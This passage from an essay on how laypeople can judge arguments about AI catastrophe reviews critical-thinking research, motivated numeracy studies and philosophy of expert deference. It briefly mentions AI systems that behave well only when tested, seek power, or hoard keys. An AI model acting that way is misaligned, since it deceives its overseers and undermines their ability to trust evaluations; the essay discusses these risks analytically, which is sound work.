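Supporters of McPeck and Willingham can cite the larger gains that Abrami's team found on subject-specific tests, where the average effect was 0.57, compared with 0.30 on general tests. But if a teacher spends a term on flawed drug trials and then sets an exam on them, students may do well by remembering examples. On standardised subject-specific tests, which teachers can't tailor to their own lessons, the average effect was only 0.40.

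Another problem with using the figure to support McPeck is that all of these courses set out to teach critical thinking, so their results don't show what knowledge would achieve by itself. An experiment in the American Educator article comes closer to a fair test. As part of their normal course, some psychology students learned principles for judging evidence, such as the difference between a correlation and an experiment, while others learned about memory. Both groups were learning psychology, but the students who had learned to judge evidence did better at evaluating psychological research.

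Research on college students fits a middle position. Yang (2026) reviewed this work in *Easier Said Than Taught* and concluded that teaching critical thinking within a subject helps students with similar problems (near transfer), but that getting them to apply it to very different ones (far transfer) remains difficult. In one study Yang describes, physics students taught to compare their data with a model were four times as likely as others to identify a limitation of a physical model. Looking for a model's limitations is also valuable when assessing AI forecasts, but the study doesn't show that these students would do it outside physics.

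### What a reader needs for each premise

Evaluating even a very short argument takes both reasoning and knowledge of the subject, for different purposes. *Critical Thinking in the Armchair, the Classroom, and the Lab* gives a Cold War example, the argument that the United States should build the MX missile because it is affordable and would make nuclear war less likely by intimidating the Russians. A reader can use logic to see that the conclusion depends heavily on the claim about intimidation, but judging that claim requires knowledge of the missile, the weapons on both sides, and how Soviet leaders were likely to react. The same division between reasoning and knowledge applies to Carlsmith's six premises.

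| Premise | What general skills can check | What takes domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Whether the case for "possible" also supports "affordable" | What current systems can do, what drives progress, and how test scores relate to real work |
| Incentives | Whether a reason to build useful AI is also a reason to build AI that plans and acts by itself | Whether companies and armies could get the same results from more limited systems |
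| Alignment difficulty | Whether the evidence supports the comparison in the premise or only shows that alignment is hard | How training shapes a system's behaviour, and what safety evaluations can detect |
| Power-seeking | Whether the argument jumps from "power would help" to "the system will seek power" | What deployed systems have access to, and how well people monitor them |
| Disempowerment | Whether the estimate assumes that a trillion dollars of damage has already happened | How governments, companies and security teams respond to attacks and failures |
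| Catastrophe | Whether the argument treats any loss of human power as a loss of everything valuable | Very little about AI, but a good deal of ethics and political philosophy |

Technical knowledge helps most with the premise about alignment difficulty. The advice to consider alternative explanations doesn't help readers much if they know too little to think of the relevant ones. Suppose a developer announces that a new system has passed every test for power-seeking. A reader with good general habits will ask what else could explain the result, but if they know nothing about how AI is trained, they may think only of carelessness and fraud. A reader who knows that developers reward the behaviour they can observe will also consider whether the system has learned to behave well during tests. This reader can then ask whether the system could tell that it was being tested, and whether the test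 gave it any realistic opportunity to gain power.

General skills still matter when a reader looks for the missing knowledge. In the missile example, figures on Soviet forces came from the American defence department, a Swedish peace institute and the United Nations, and they didn't match. A reader had to ask who produced each set of figures, what it included, and whether the differences affected the argument. Readers face the same questions with evidence about AI, because the companies that build the systems also run many of the tests.

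### Does knowing about AI change how risky it seems?

If knowledge of the subject matters more, people who know more about AI might judge its risks differently. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. The researchers could not explain this by how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or by how much they feared its effect on humanity. They suggest instead that AI seems more magical to people who don't understand it. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor guide to what someone thinks of its dangers, and a course that makes people more wary of chatbots hasn't necessarily changed their view of catastrophic risk.

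Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), is more directly relevant. Field asked them about their views on AI safety and which of its concepts they knew. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the idea, used in Carlsmith's argument, that power is useful for almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

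The survey is correlational, so it doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, and other explanations are at least as plausible. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. They may also have worried colleagues who use these terms at work. And an expert can study the idea behind instrumental convergence closely and reject it, as Thorstad largely does.

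To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group how AI systems are trained and tested, then compare that group with people who had learned about something else. The results would support McPeck's view only if the first group became better at telling strong arguments from weak ones on both sides of the debate.

### The trouble with a question that spans several fields

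Field's survey also raises a problem for the view that knowledge of the subject matters more. Nearly four-fifths of the AI specialists surveyed didn't recognise the name of a central idea in the debate about AI risk. Domain knowledge here includes both how to build AI systems and the arguments about their long-run dangers, and a person can have the first without the second. Assessing the premises about incentives and disempowerment also requires economics, computer security and political science, and assessing the last premise requires ethics.

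Expertise doesn't transfer well across such boundaries. According to the American Educator article, neurologists are not good at diagnosing heart conditions, although they do better than novices. If doctors struggle with a neighbouring branch of medicine, a machine-learning engineer has no special claim to know how a government would respond to a trillion dollars of damage. By McPeck's standard, hardly anyone is qualified to judge Carlsmith's whole argument. More knowledge also doesn't guarantee agreement, since specialists who have studied AI for years still give very different estimates of the risk.

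Experts can also make simple mistakes within their own field. *Critical Thinking in the Armchair, the Classroom, and the Lab* describes a prominent biologist who said on television that releasing a genetically altered bacterium onto potato crops would almost certainly have no important environmental effects. His reason was that the genetic change was small. A viewer who knew no biology could have pointed out that small causes sometimes have large effects. The same objection applies to the claim that a new AI model must be safe because it differs only slightly from the last one.

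General skills have an advantage here that McPeck underrated. Someone has to combine the engineer's view of the third premise with the political scientist's view of the fifth, and check that both use the same definitions and assume the same earlier events. *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction* argues that teaching critical thinking separately within each subject does little to prepare people for work that crosses subjects.

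The public also has limited time. Willingham recommends three to five years of practice for skills students are meant to keep, and notes that within three years students forget roughly half of what they learned in half a school year. A campaign could still explain a few useful facts, such as how developers train a model and what a safety test involves. Its organisers would have to choose the facts, and their choice could easily favour one side. They might describe the agent that learned to hoard keys, or the chatbot that gave sensible moral reasons for refusing to harm people. Both stories are true, but an audience that heard only the first would probably be more worried than one that heard only the second.

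## The view that political identity steers reasoning

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, thinks people often have all the skill and knowledge they need to judge arguments on politically charged questions. He differs from those who want to teach skills or facts, who think people misjudge arguments because they lack them. Kahan's explanation starts with what a belief does for the person who holds it.

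Being wrong about climate change does an ordinary American no harm, because one person's votes and purchases make no noticeable difference to the climate. But where a position on climate change shows which political group someone belongs to, a person who disagrees with their group can lose friends, standing in the community and even work. It therefore makes sense for each individual to believe what the group believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, describe the outcome as a kind of tragedy of the commons. Each person benefits from agreeing with their group, but when everyone does so, society struggles to agree on the facts it needs to protect itself.

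The theory that political identity steers reasoning is called identity-protective cognition. Kahan thinks the process is unconscious and takes no special ability, since almost anyone can work out what their friends think. Ability matters when someone has to defend the group's position, because a person who is good with data can find support that others would miss. Kahan therefore expects the best reasoners to be the most divided.

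He contrasts this with what he calls the science comprehension thesis, which holds that people disagree about scientific questions because they understand little science and rely on quick intuitions. If that were right, people who reason better should be less divided.

Kahan limits his claim to a few subjects. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, or over the health risks of mobile phone radiation. On questions like these, he expects better reasoners to reach better conclusions, as teachers of general skills would predict.

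### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013 Kahan's team tested the two theories on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, the ability to use numbers and the inclination to think carefully about them. Each participant also saw one small table of results, which in one version came from a fictional trial of a new skin rash cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
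|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without totals or percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't. To answer correctly, they had to work out the proportion of each group that improved. Of the cream users, 223 out of 298 improved, compared with 107 out of 128 of the others, so the cream users did worse.

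Most people notice that 223 is much bigger than 75, or than 107, and conclude that the cream works. The researchers chose the numbers so that both of these shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Another group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 cream users had got worse. For them the correct answer was that the cream helped, but the shortcuts suggested that it did harm.

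The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were now cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that hadn't, and the columns showed whether crime had risen or fallen. In one version, crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban and in 107 of the 128 without one, so the cities with a ban did better. The other version swapped the headings, so the cities with a ban did worse. Liberals would welcome the first result and conservatives the second.

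Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, accuracy depended heavily on numeracy and hardly at all on politics. About 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy found the right answer, compared with fewer than 50% of the top half as a whole. In the gun ban version, only 57% of the top tenth got it right.

Kahan's team then used a statistical model to compare people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered seven. Among the low scorers, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among the high scorers, the gap was 45 points. Kahan's team called this growth in polarisation with numeracy "motivated numeracy".

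| Estimated gain in accuracy from high numeracy | Correct answer welcome | Correct answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

When the correct answer is unwelcome, the gains from numerical skill are too small to distinguish from zero. Kahan's explanation is that even skilled people stop thinking once the shortcut gives them an answer they like. If it gives the opposite answer, they look again, do the divisions and find that the data support their side. Less skilled people have the same reason to look again but can't do the calculation.

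High numeracy didn't reduce accuracy in any of the four cases, so these figures are less bleak than the usual summary that intelligence makes people worse at politics. The gap widened because more numerate people were better at finding the answers they welcomed, but little or no better at finding the others. This evidence suggests that a more numerate public would be more divided but also right more often. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, but with a margin of error of 16, the true figure could be as low as 4.

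Kahan's explanation may also not involve motivated reasoning at all. He defines it as adjusting the weight of evidence to suit the group's position. But the skilled partisan who does the divisions weighs the evidence correctly, and the one who stops early never weighs it properly. The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) that the process involves "motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". If they are right, the fault is that people check some conclusions more carefully than others, which seems easier for a teacher to correct than a hidden bias in how they weigh evidence.

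### Science literacy and divided beliefs

In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used a long-running national survey to study Americans' beliefs about real controversies, rather than their responses to an artificial table. They asked whether people with more education and greater science literacy were more or less divided on six subjects.

Drummond and Fischhoff found that beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with both politics and religion, while beliefs about climate change varied with politics alone. Better educated and more scientifically literate people were more divided on all four topics. They found little division of this kind on nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

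*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020) reports a similar pattern on immigration. People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed more if they scored higher on tests of numeracy, economics and science.

Neither study can show whether knowledge causes the division. Educated people may follow politics more closely and so have a clearer idea of what their side thinks. They may also have read more, from sources they already agreed with. Someone who knows little science and pays no attention to politics has fewer reasons to hold a consistent view on stem cells.

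The results on nanotechnology and genetically modified food fit Kahan's view that only some subjects become signs of political loyalty. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook suggest there may be fewer such subjects than people suppose. They picked a range of scientific controversies that seemed likely to divide Americans by ideology, and found very little partisan disagreement on most. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs. Climate change may therefore be a poor model for public disputes about science in general. Whether AI risk is more like climate change or nanotechnology depends on how far the parties have taken sides on it.

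### Repeating the experiment

In Kahan's experiment, people read the table more accurately when the right answer suited their politics, a result called ideological bias. This bias was greater among numerate people, a result called motivated numeracy. Later studies have had to test the two results separately, and ideological bias has held up well but motivated numeracy has not.

Early replications found the same pattern. Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people, and another study tested 504 Australians with climate change in place of gun control. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, count these among four successful replications, though they note that a replication by the original team is less persuasive than one by other researchers.

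Their own study asked British and Dutch participants to read a table showing whether a fictional policy of stricter entry rules for immigrants had raised or lowered radicalisation. Before seeing the table, participants spent ten minutes researching the subject online, using either a search engine or a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. Which tool they used made no difference, and only 43% read the table correctly, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. People's answers leaned towards their political outlook, as in Kahan's study, but the lean was no stronger or weaker among the highly numerate. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money at 746, so they could have missed a small effect.

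In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson of Linköping University and his colleagues fixed their methods of analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They too found that people's answers followed their ideology, but found no good evidence that numeracy strengthened this tendency in the way Kahan had predicted.

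*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) has the best sample so far, a large probability sample of Americans, which represents the population better than a panel of volunteers. It tested five contentious issues. Participants again did better when the table suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether or not it did.

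At least one study from 2022 did find the numeracy effect. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that numerate people were better at telling two fictional studies apart, but its data couldn't show whether numeracy changed the influence of their existing attitudes. Taken together, the larger and more careful tests make it unlikely that numeracy reliably increases bias, but they also give little reason to think that numeracy removes it.

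### Making the table easier to read

If people fall back on their politics because the calculation is tedious, doing it for them should help. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, 2025) tested this in two British experiments with 974 and 1,004 participants. Some participants saw the skin cream table, and others saw fictional data on whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed rules on Muslim prayer rooms.

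The researchers measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority, tradition and conservative values. Their main analysis compared people with especially high and especially low scores, which left about 320 participants in each experiment.

Everyone attempted the problem, then saw it again with help. In the first experiment, the help was a passage that worked through the divisions and gave the percentages. Overall accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the ideological bias fell only slightly. In the second, the table also showed the percentages next to the counts. Accuracy rose from 51% to 72%, and most of the bias among the high scorers disappeared.

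| Prayer-room problem, second experiment | Correct with counts only | Correct with percentages added |
|---|---|---|
| Low authoritarianism, welcome answer (extremism fell) | 65.8% | 86.8% |
| Low authoritarianism, unwelcome answer (extremism rose) | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| High authoritarianism, welcome answer (extremism rose) | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| High authoritarianism, unwelcome answer (extremism fell) | 31.1% | 62.2% |

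The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers fell from 33 points to 2 for people with high scores, and from 19 to 13 for people with low scores. These figures come from only 171 people in four groups, and no comparison group saw the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may be due to the second try. As in most of the other recent studies, numerate people were more accurate overall and showed no extra bias.

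The contrast between the two experiments gives reason to doubt that instruction would fix the problem. The passage in the first experiment was a short lesson that contained the answer. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't read it closely, since nothing depended on their getting the problem right. People who have learned a method may likewise not use it when a quick answer already suits them.

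Printing the running product beside the six probabilities in Carlsmith's argument would spare readers the arithmetic, but they would still have to judge whether 40% is a sensible figure for alignment difficulty. That judgment takes much more effort than reading a percentage in a table, and readers' existing beliefs can influence it far more.

### The case for different starting beliefs

All these studies found that people's answers leaned towards their politics. Kahan attributes this to loyalty, but prior beliefs could also explain it. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe as well as in which group they belong to, and people with different prior beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022) are among the researchers who make this argument, in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically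 motivated reasoning*.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that gun bans reduce crime, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a new study that reports a reduction. Neither knows the researchers, so each initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the study is sound. For simplicity, suppose a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one is right half the time.

From Ann's point of view, a sound study had an 80% chance of reporting a reduction and an unsound one had a 50% chance. For her, the probability that the study is sound is therefore 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. Bob gave a sound study only a 20% chance of reporting a reduction, so for him the probability is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Ann now thinks the study is probably sound and Bob thinks it is probably unsound. Both have followed the rules of probability exactly, though an onlooker might accuse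 them of bias.

The study still moves both of them in the same direction. By the same rules, Ann's confidence that bans reduce crime rises from 80% to 92%, and Bob's from 20% to 43%. People who reason this way would move closer to agreement with enough good evidence, whereas people protecting their identity might not.

Kahan's design can't distinguish between these two kinds of reasoner. Researchers can randomly assign which table a person sees, but not the person's party or long-held beliefs about guns. Most liberals expect gun bans to work and most conservatives expect them to fail, so both theories predict that the two groups will respond differently to the same numbers.

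When Stagnaro and colleagues asked people about their prior beliefs and adjusted for them, the partisan gap remained, which suggests that prior beliefs don't explain all of it. But a short survey question captures a belief only roughly. The adjustment can also hide motivated reasoning, because a person may have acquired the prior belief that way years earlier, for example by choosing to read only newspapers they agreed with. The psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues have called this problem "an empirical catch-22".

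Prior beliefs can affect how hard people check the table problem, even though it asks what the numbers show and not whether gun bans work. A shopper who expects to pay $30 will go through a $300 bill line by line, but will probably glance at a $32 bill and pay. Although Gustafsson and colleagues argue that a biased answer is irrational wherever the bias comes from, checking surprising results more carefully is a sensible use of limited time, and it would produce much the same pattern that Kahan found.

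Some details of the experiments suggest that people's prior expectations affect their answers. In the original study, people of average politics were about 26 points more likely to find the right answer when that answer was that the gun ban had raised crime. Kahan's team hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political outlooks expected such a ban to be ineffective. In some later studies, participants did better when the skin cream worked than when it made rashes worse. A skin cream doesn't affect anyone's standing among their friends, but most people expect a treatment to do some good.

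The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment to separate the influence of politics from that of prior beliefs. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants estimated the answers to factual questions on subjects such as crime and immigration, choosing a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their estimate, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that never did. Since participants considered both directions equally likely, their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust one message over the other, but they still put more trust in messages that suited their politics.

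So politically motivated reasoning exists, and different starting beliefs can't explain all partisan disagreement about evidence. Thaler's result doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap in Kahan's table experiment. Both probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the subject.

### How far partisans move when they see evidence

If loyalty usually overpowered evidence, showing partisans some evidence would change few minds. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tested how much people change their minds when shown evidence. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, so none can choose a method that favours their own theory. Some of this team thought conservatives were the most rigid in their beliefs, some thought both sides were equally rigid, and others thought people at the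 political extremes were the most rigid. The team included Philip Tetlock, who co-led the forecasting tournaments described earlier.

The team listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. The only one they could agree was fair was how far people revise a belief after seeing evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans in total, participants rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, read some evidence for each claim, and rated it again. The claims came in matched pairs, such as one that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and one that state economies do better under Republican governors.

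Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of participants raised their rating after reading the evidence, and between 11% and 25% lowered it. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20 points towards the evidence and conservatives 18. In the second, the averages were 15 and 13. People with more extreme views moved less, but only by 1 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremism.

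This is good evidence against the idea that partisans, or one party's supporters in particular, are immune to facts. It is weaker evidence against Kahan. The averages combine claims participants would have liked with claims they wouldn't, so they don't show how much less people shifted when the evidence was unwelcome. Participants also read one side's evidence, attributed to a university, with no opponent to answer it and no friends watching. In a real political dispute, people usually hear a reply from their own side within hours. Some participants may have shifted because they guessed the researchers wanted them to, and the team didn't check whether the new beliefs lasted.

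### Would training make polarisation worse?

Present evidence gives no good reason to expect a course in reasoning to drive people further apart. The main basis for that fear was motivated numeracy, an effect that did not appear in some of the most careful replications. Even in Kahan's original data, numerate people were no less accurate than anyone else when the correct answer was unwelcome.

The fear also depends on treating differences between people as effects of teaching. Kahan and the researchers who followed him compared people who were already good with numbers with people who weren't, and didn't teach either group. Numerate people differ from others in many ways, including education and perhaps interest in politics, so the comparison can't show what a course would do. *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* (Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, 2021) reports one of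 the few experiments that did try to improve numeracy, and found that arithmetic training made people's judgments of risk more consistent. That is a gain, though it isn't the same as agreement between political opponents.

There is equally little reason to expect training to bring opponents together. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, skill raised accuracy without closing the partisan gap. A course might well improve students' discernment and still leave them as divided as before. Kahan calls the teaching of critical reasoning "immensely important", but he doesn't expect it to end disputes over subjects that have become tests of loyalty. He would rather keep factual questions from becoming such tests. For AI risk, that would mean avoiding messages that present worry, or the lack of it, as one political side's position.

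Training could still address a weakness that Kahan's experiment seems to have exposed. People check the conclusions they dislike and accept the ones they like. A reader who hopes that AI is safe may accept Carlsmith's 5% without asking whether multiplying six probabilities makes the risk look too small. A reader who expects disaster may spot that problem at once but accept the chimpanzee analogy without questioning it. Both readers have the skills to question the arguments they accept.

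A small study by Ballarini and Sloman, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, tested one remedy. When participants had to compare rival interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than the others to choose the correct interpretation even though it contradicted their beliefs. The study had only 55 participants, too few to establish that the remedy works, and nearly all of them were liberal. A guest post for Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) also questioned whether the study convincingly replicated his work. But the exercise is simple enough to add to an ordinary lesson, and a larger trial could test it on arguments from both sides of the AI debate.

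## The view that laypeople should judge sources rather than arguments

Courses in reasoning, lessons about AI and efforts to keep party politics out of the debate all aim to help people weigh arguments for themselves. Some philosophers think most people shouldn't try this on specialist questions, and would do better to work out which experts to believe.

*Epistemic Dependence* (John Hardwig, 1985) begins with how little anyone can check of what they believe. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had the evidence for neither. After struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he suspected that he could never follow the evidence for relativity. He still thought his beliefs were rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, without knowing what those reasons are.

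Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He argues that if even physicists rely on trust, thinking for oneself about everything is a "romantic ideal" that leads to cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, laypeople may raise objections, but they have to let the experts decide whether the objections are any good.

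He allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He also concedes that when experts are divided, laypeople have no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or settle on an answer for reasons that are "admittedly nonrational". Experts are divided on most of the questions people care about in AI risk, so this concession applies to them.

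### Huemer's argument against thinking for yourself

Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, turned this line of thought against the advice that teachers usually give. He compares three strategies for a person who wants the truth about a controversial public question. "Credulity" means adopting the view that most experts hold, and "skepticism" means giving up on finding the answer. "Critical thinking" means assessing the evidence and arguments purely on their merits, with no extra weight for the fact that an expert accepts them. His argument runs as follows:

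1. Experts on a question are intelligent and well informed, and have spent a lot of time on it. An ordinary person has no special advantage over them.
2. Anyone who has to choose between two instruments should use the more reliable one, even if the other is their own eyes.
3. Suppose the experts agree. A person who thinks the question through may reach the same answer and gain nothing, reach a different answer and probably be wrong, or reach no answer and miss a truth they could have had.
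4. Suppose the experts disagree. A person who reaches no answer might as well have given up at the start. One who does reach an answer has little reason to trust it, since the question has defeated people with more knowledge and time.
5. Critical thinking is therefore never the best of the three strategies.

Huemer also imagines a student who has passed a critical thinking course, thoroughly studies a question in moral philosophy, and tells a professor the answer. Hardly any professor would accept it on the student's word. But if the student's method isn't reliable enough to convince the professor, it's hard to see why it should convince the student.

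Huemer argues against the compromise of weighing one's own assessment alongside the experts' opinions. He says that a layperson's impression deserves less weight than a single expert's, so it should count for very little when there are many experts, and that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. His argument seems right for questions on which experts agree.

Another reply is that deferring to experts takes critical thinking too. Someone has to find out who the experts are, what they agree on, and whether a newspaper has reported them correctly. Huemer's definition leaves this work out, but it still involves evaluating claims and evidence. This doesn't justify the usual classroom advice, though, because on this reply laypeople should still spend their effort on sources. Vaidya objects in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking* that critical thinking has value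 besides reliability, because it helps people form a "critical identity". That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but forming a critical identity won't make anyone's beliefs about AI more accurate.

Huemer grants that critical thinking may be a layperson's best option when bias has stopped many experts from thinking properly. But the layperson needs evidence that ordinary people are less biased. Someone who dismisses AI researchers as biased by money or fear would have to show that their own judgment is less biased.

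Specialists disagree about AI catastrophe, so under his fourth step Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgment. But disagreement doesn't mean that every specialist is unreliable. If half the thermometers in a box read 10 degrees and half read 30, some may still work perfectly, and the sensible response is to look for the broken ones. Huemer also treats belief as all or nothing, while the dispute about AI is largely over probabilities. A voter who suspends judgment on whether catastrophe will happen still has to decide whether to support a law against it, and that may depend on whether the chance is nearer 0.1% or 25%.

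### Research that is safer for laypeople

In *Do your own research!* (Levy, 2022), the philosopher Neil Levy points out that people who reject official accounts often do more research than people who accept them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some online groups opposed to masks encouraged members to analyse raw infection figures and held tutorials on how to do it. Levy thinks such effort is likely to lead people astray, because plausible but misleading evidence is plentiful and recognising it takes very specific expertise.

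He recommends "shallow research" instead, which means reading reliable sources written for non-experts to decide whom to trust. A reader who is unsure about the Holocaust denier David Irving can read a book by the historian Richard Evans rather than search the German archives. He thinks people who want to go deeper should do so to understand the subject, and should treat any conflict with the expert view as probably their own mistake, as pupils do when a school experiment seems to refute Hooke's law.

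Shallow research can show a reader the range of serious views on AI risk. The advice for deeper research is harder to follow, because there's no agreed result to check against. A reader who concludes that Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is too low can't tell whether they or Carlsmith made the mistake. They may still understand much better why people disagree about it, which is most of what Levy hopes for from such research.

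### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over another, a problem that Hardwig and Huemer leave unsolved. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and other appraisals by fellow experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

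Arguments are of limited help to laypeople because they usually contain "esoteric" statements, whose truth an outsider can't check. Carlsmith's argument mixes these with statements anyone can assess. Most people can form a view on whether damage equal to six Hurricane Katrinas would cause humanity's downfall, but few can say whether training a system against visible power-seeking would remove the tendency or only hide it.

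Goldman suggests that novices can still judge experts by watching how they debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers are weak evidence of expertise, since a coached speaker can produce them. The exchange between Carlsmith and Soares shows another difficulty. Carlsmith answered the complaint about multiplying stages but made concessions on the disempowerment premise. A novice might take this as a sign that he was losing, or that he is honest and worth trusting.

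Credentials don't separate the two sides either. Hinton and Mitchell are both established AI scientists. Their qualifications show that they understand AI, which is only part of what judging Carlsmith's argument requires. Credentials are also only as reliable as the field that awards them. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, whose members have many qualifications but, according to Dawes, doubtful expertise. No university has a record of training people who then correctly predicted AI catastrophes, or their absence, so nobody can certify that skill.

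### How many researchers are worried

Counting how many experts hold a view seems simpler, and surveys of AI researchers make it possible. The best known is from 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

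*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Two opposing campaigns could therefore both quote the survey correctly, one saying that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% and the other that up to half put it at 10% or more.

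These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser said in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 round were "coming soon", but a paper from November 2026 still used the 2023 answers as its measure of expert opinion. Newer surveys cover different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. However, people with very different estimates of the risk can hold that view about policy.

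*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks, which ranged from false information to weapons, had a greater than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five. But "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By Carlsmith's comparison, Hurricane Katrina alone would pass the financial threshold. A newspaper that set these results beside the 2023 median would give the false impression that fear of extinction had risen sharply.

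Even a clear majority of experts can be weaker evidence than it appears, as Goldman shows using probability theory. Suppose a novice thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that an expert is four times as likely to endorse it if it's true as if it's false. After one endorsement, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. A second such expert who reaches the same view independently raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first says, they would echo the first's endorsement whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if the second expert copies the first only some of the time, provided they are no more likely to copy a true claim than a false one.

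David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle, arguing that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. There are exceptions, since people who choose carefully whom to follow add some information by their choice. But the basic warning still seems sound, because counting copies as separate opinions would make any claim look better supported than it is.

In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so 241 similar answers may provide little more evidence than a handful would.

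Human experts can have the same problem. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, then asked them to read memos by leading members of the group before polling them. If that's right, the 59 answers are weaker evidence than 59 independent ones would be. The same applies to the opinions of sceptics who mainly read and quote one another.

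### Experts with something to sell

A source's interests are often easy to find out, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers might therefore discount what AI companies and their staff say about AI safety.

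But some of the starkest warnings come from those companies. One example is CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), about a senior employee of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A warning about one's own product seems to go against self-interest, which would make it more believable. But it could also serve that interest by making the product sound powerful or the researcher's safety work sound essential. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that the number lends scientific authority to a claim that no data supports.

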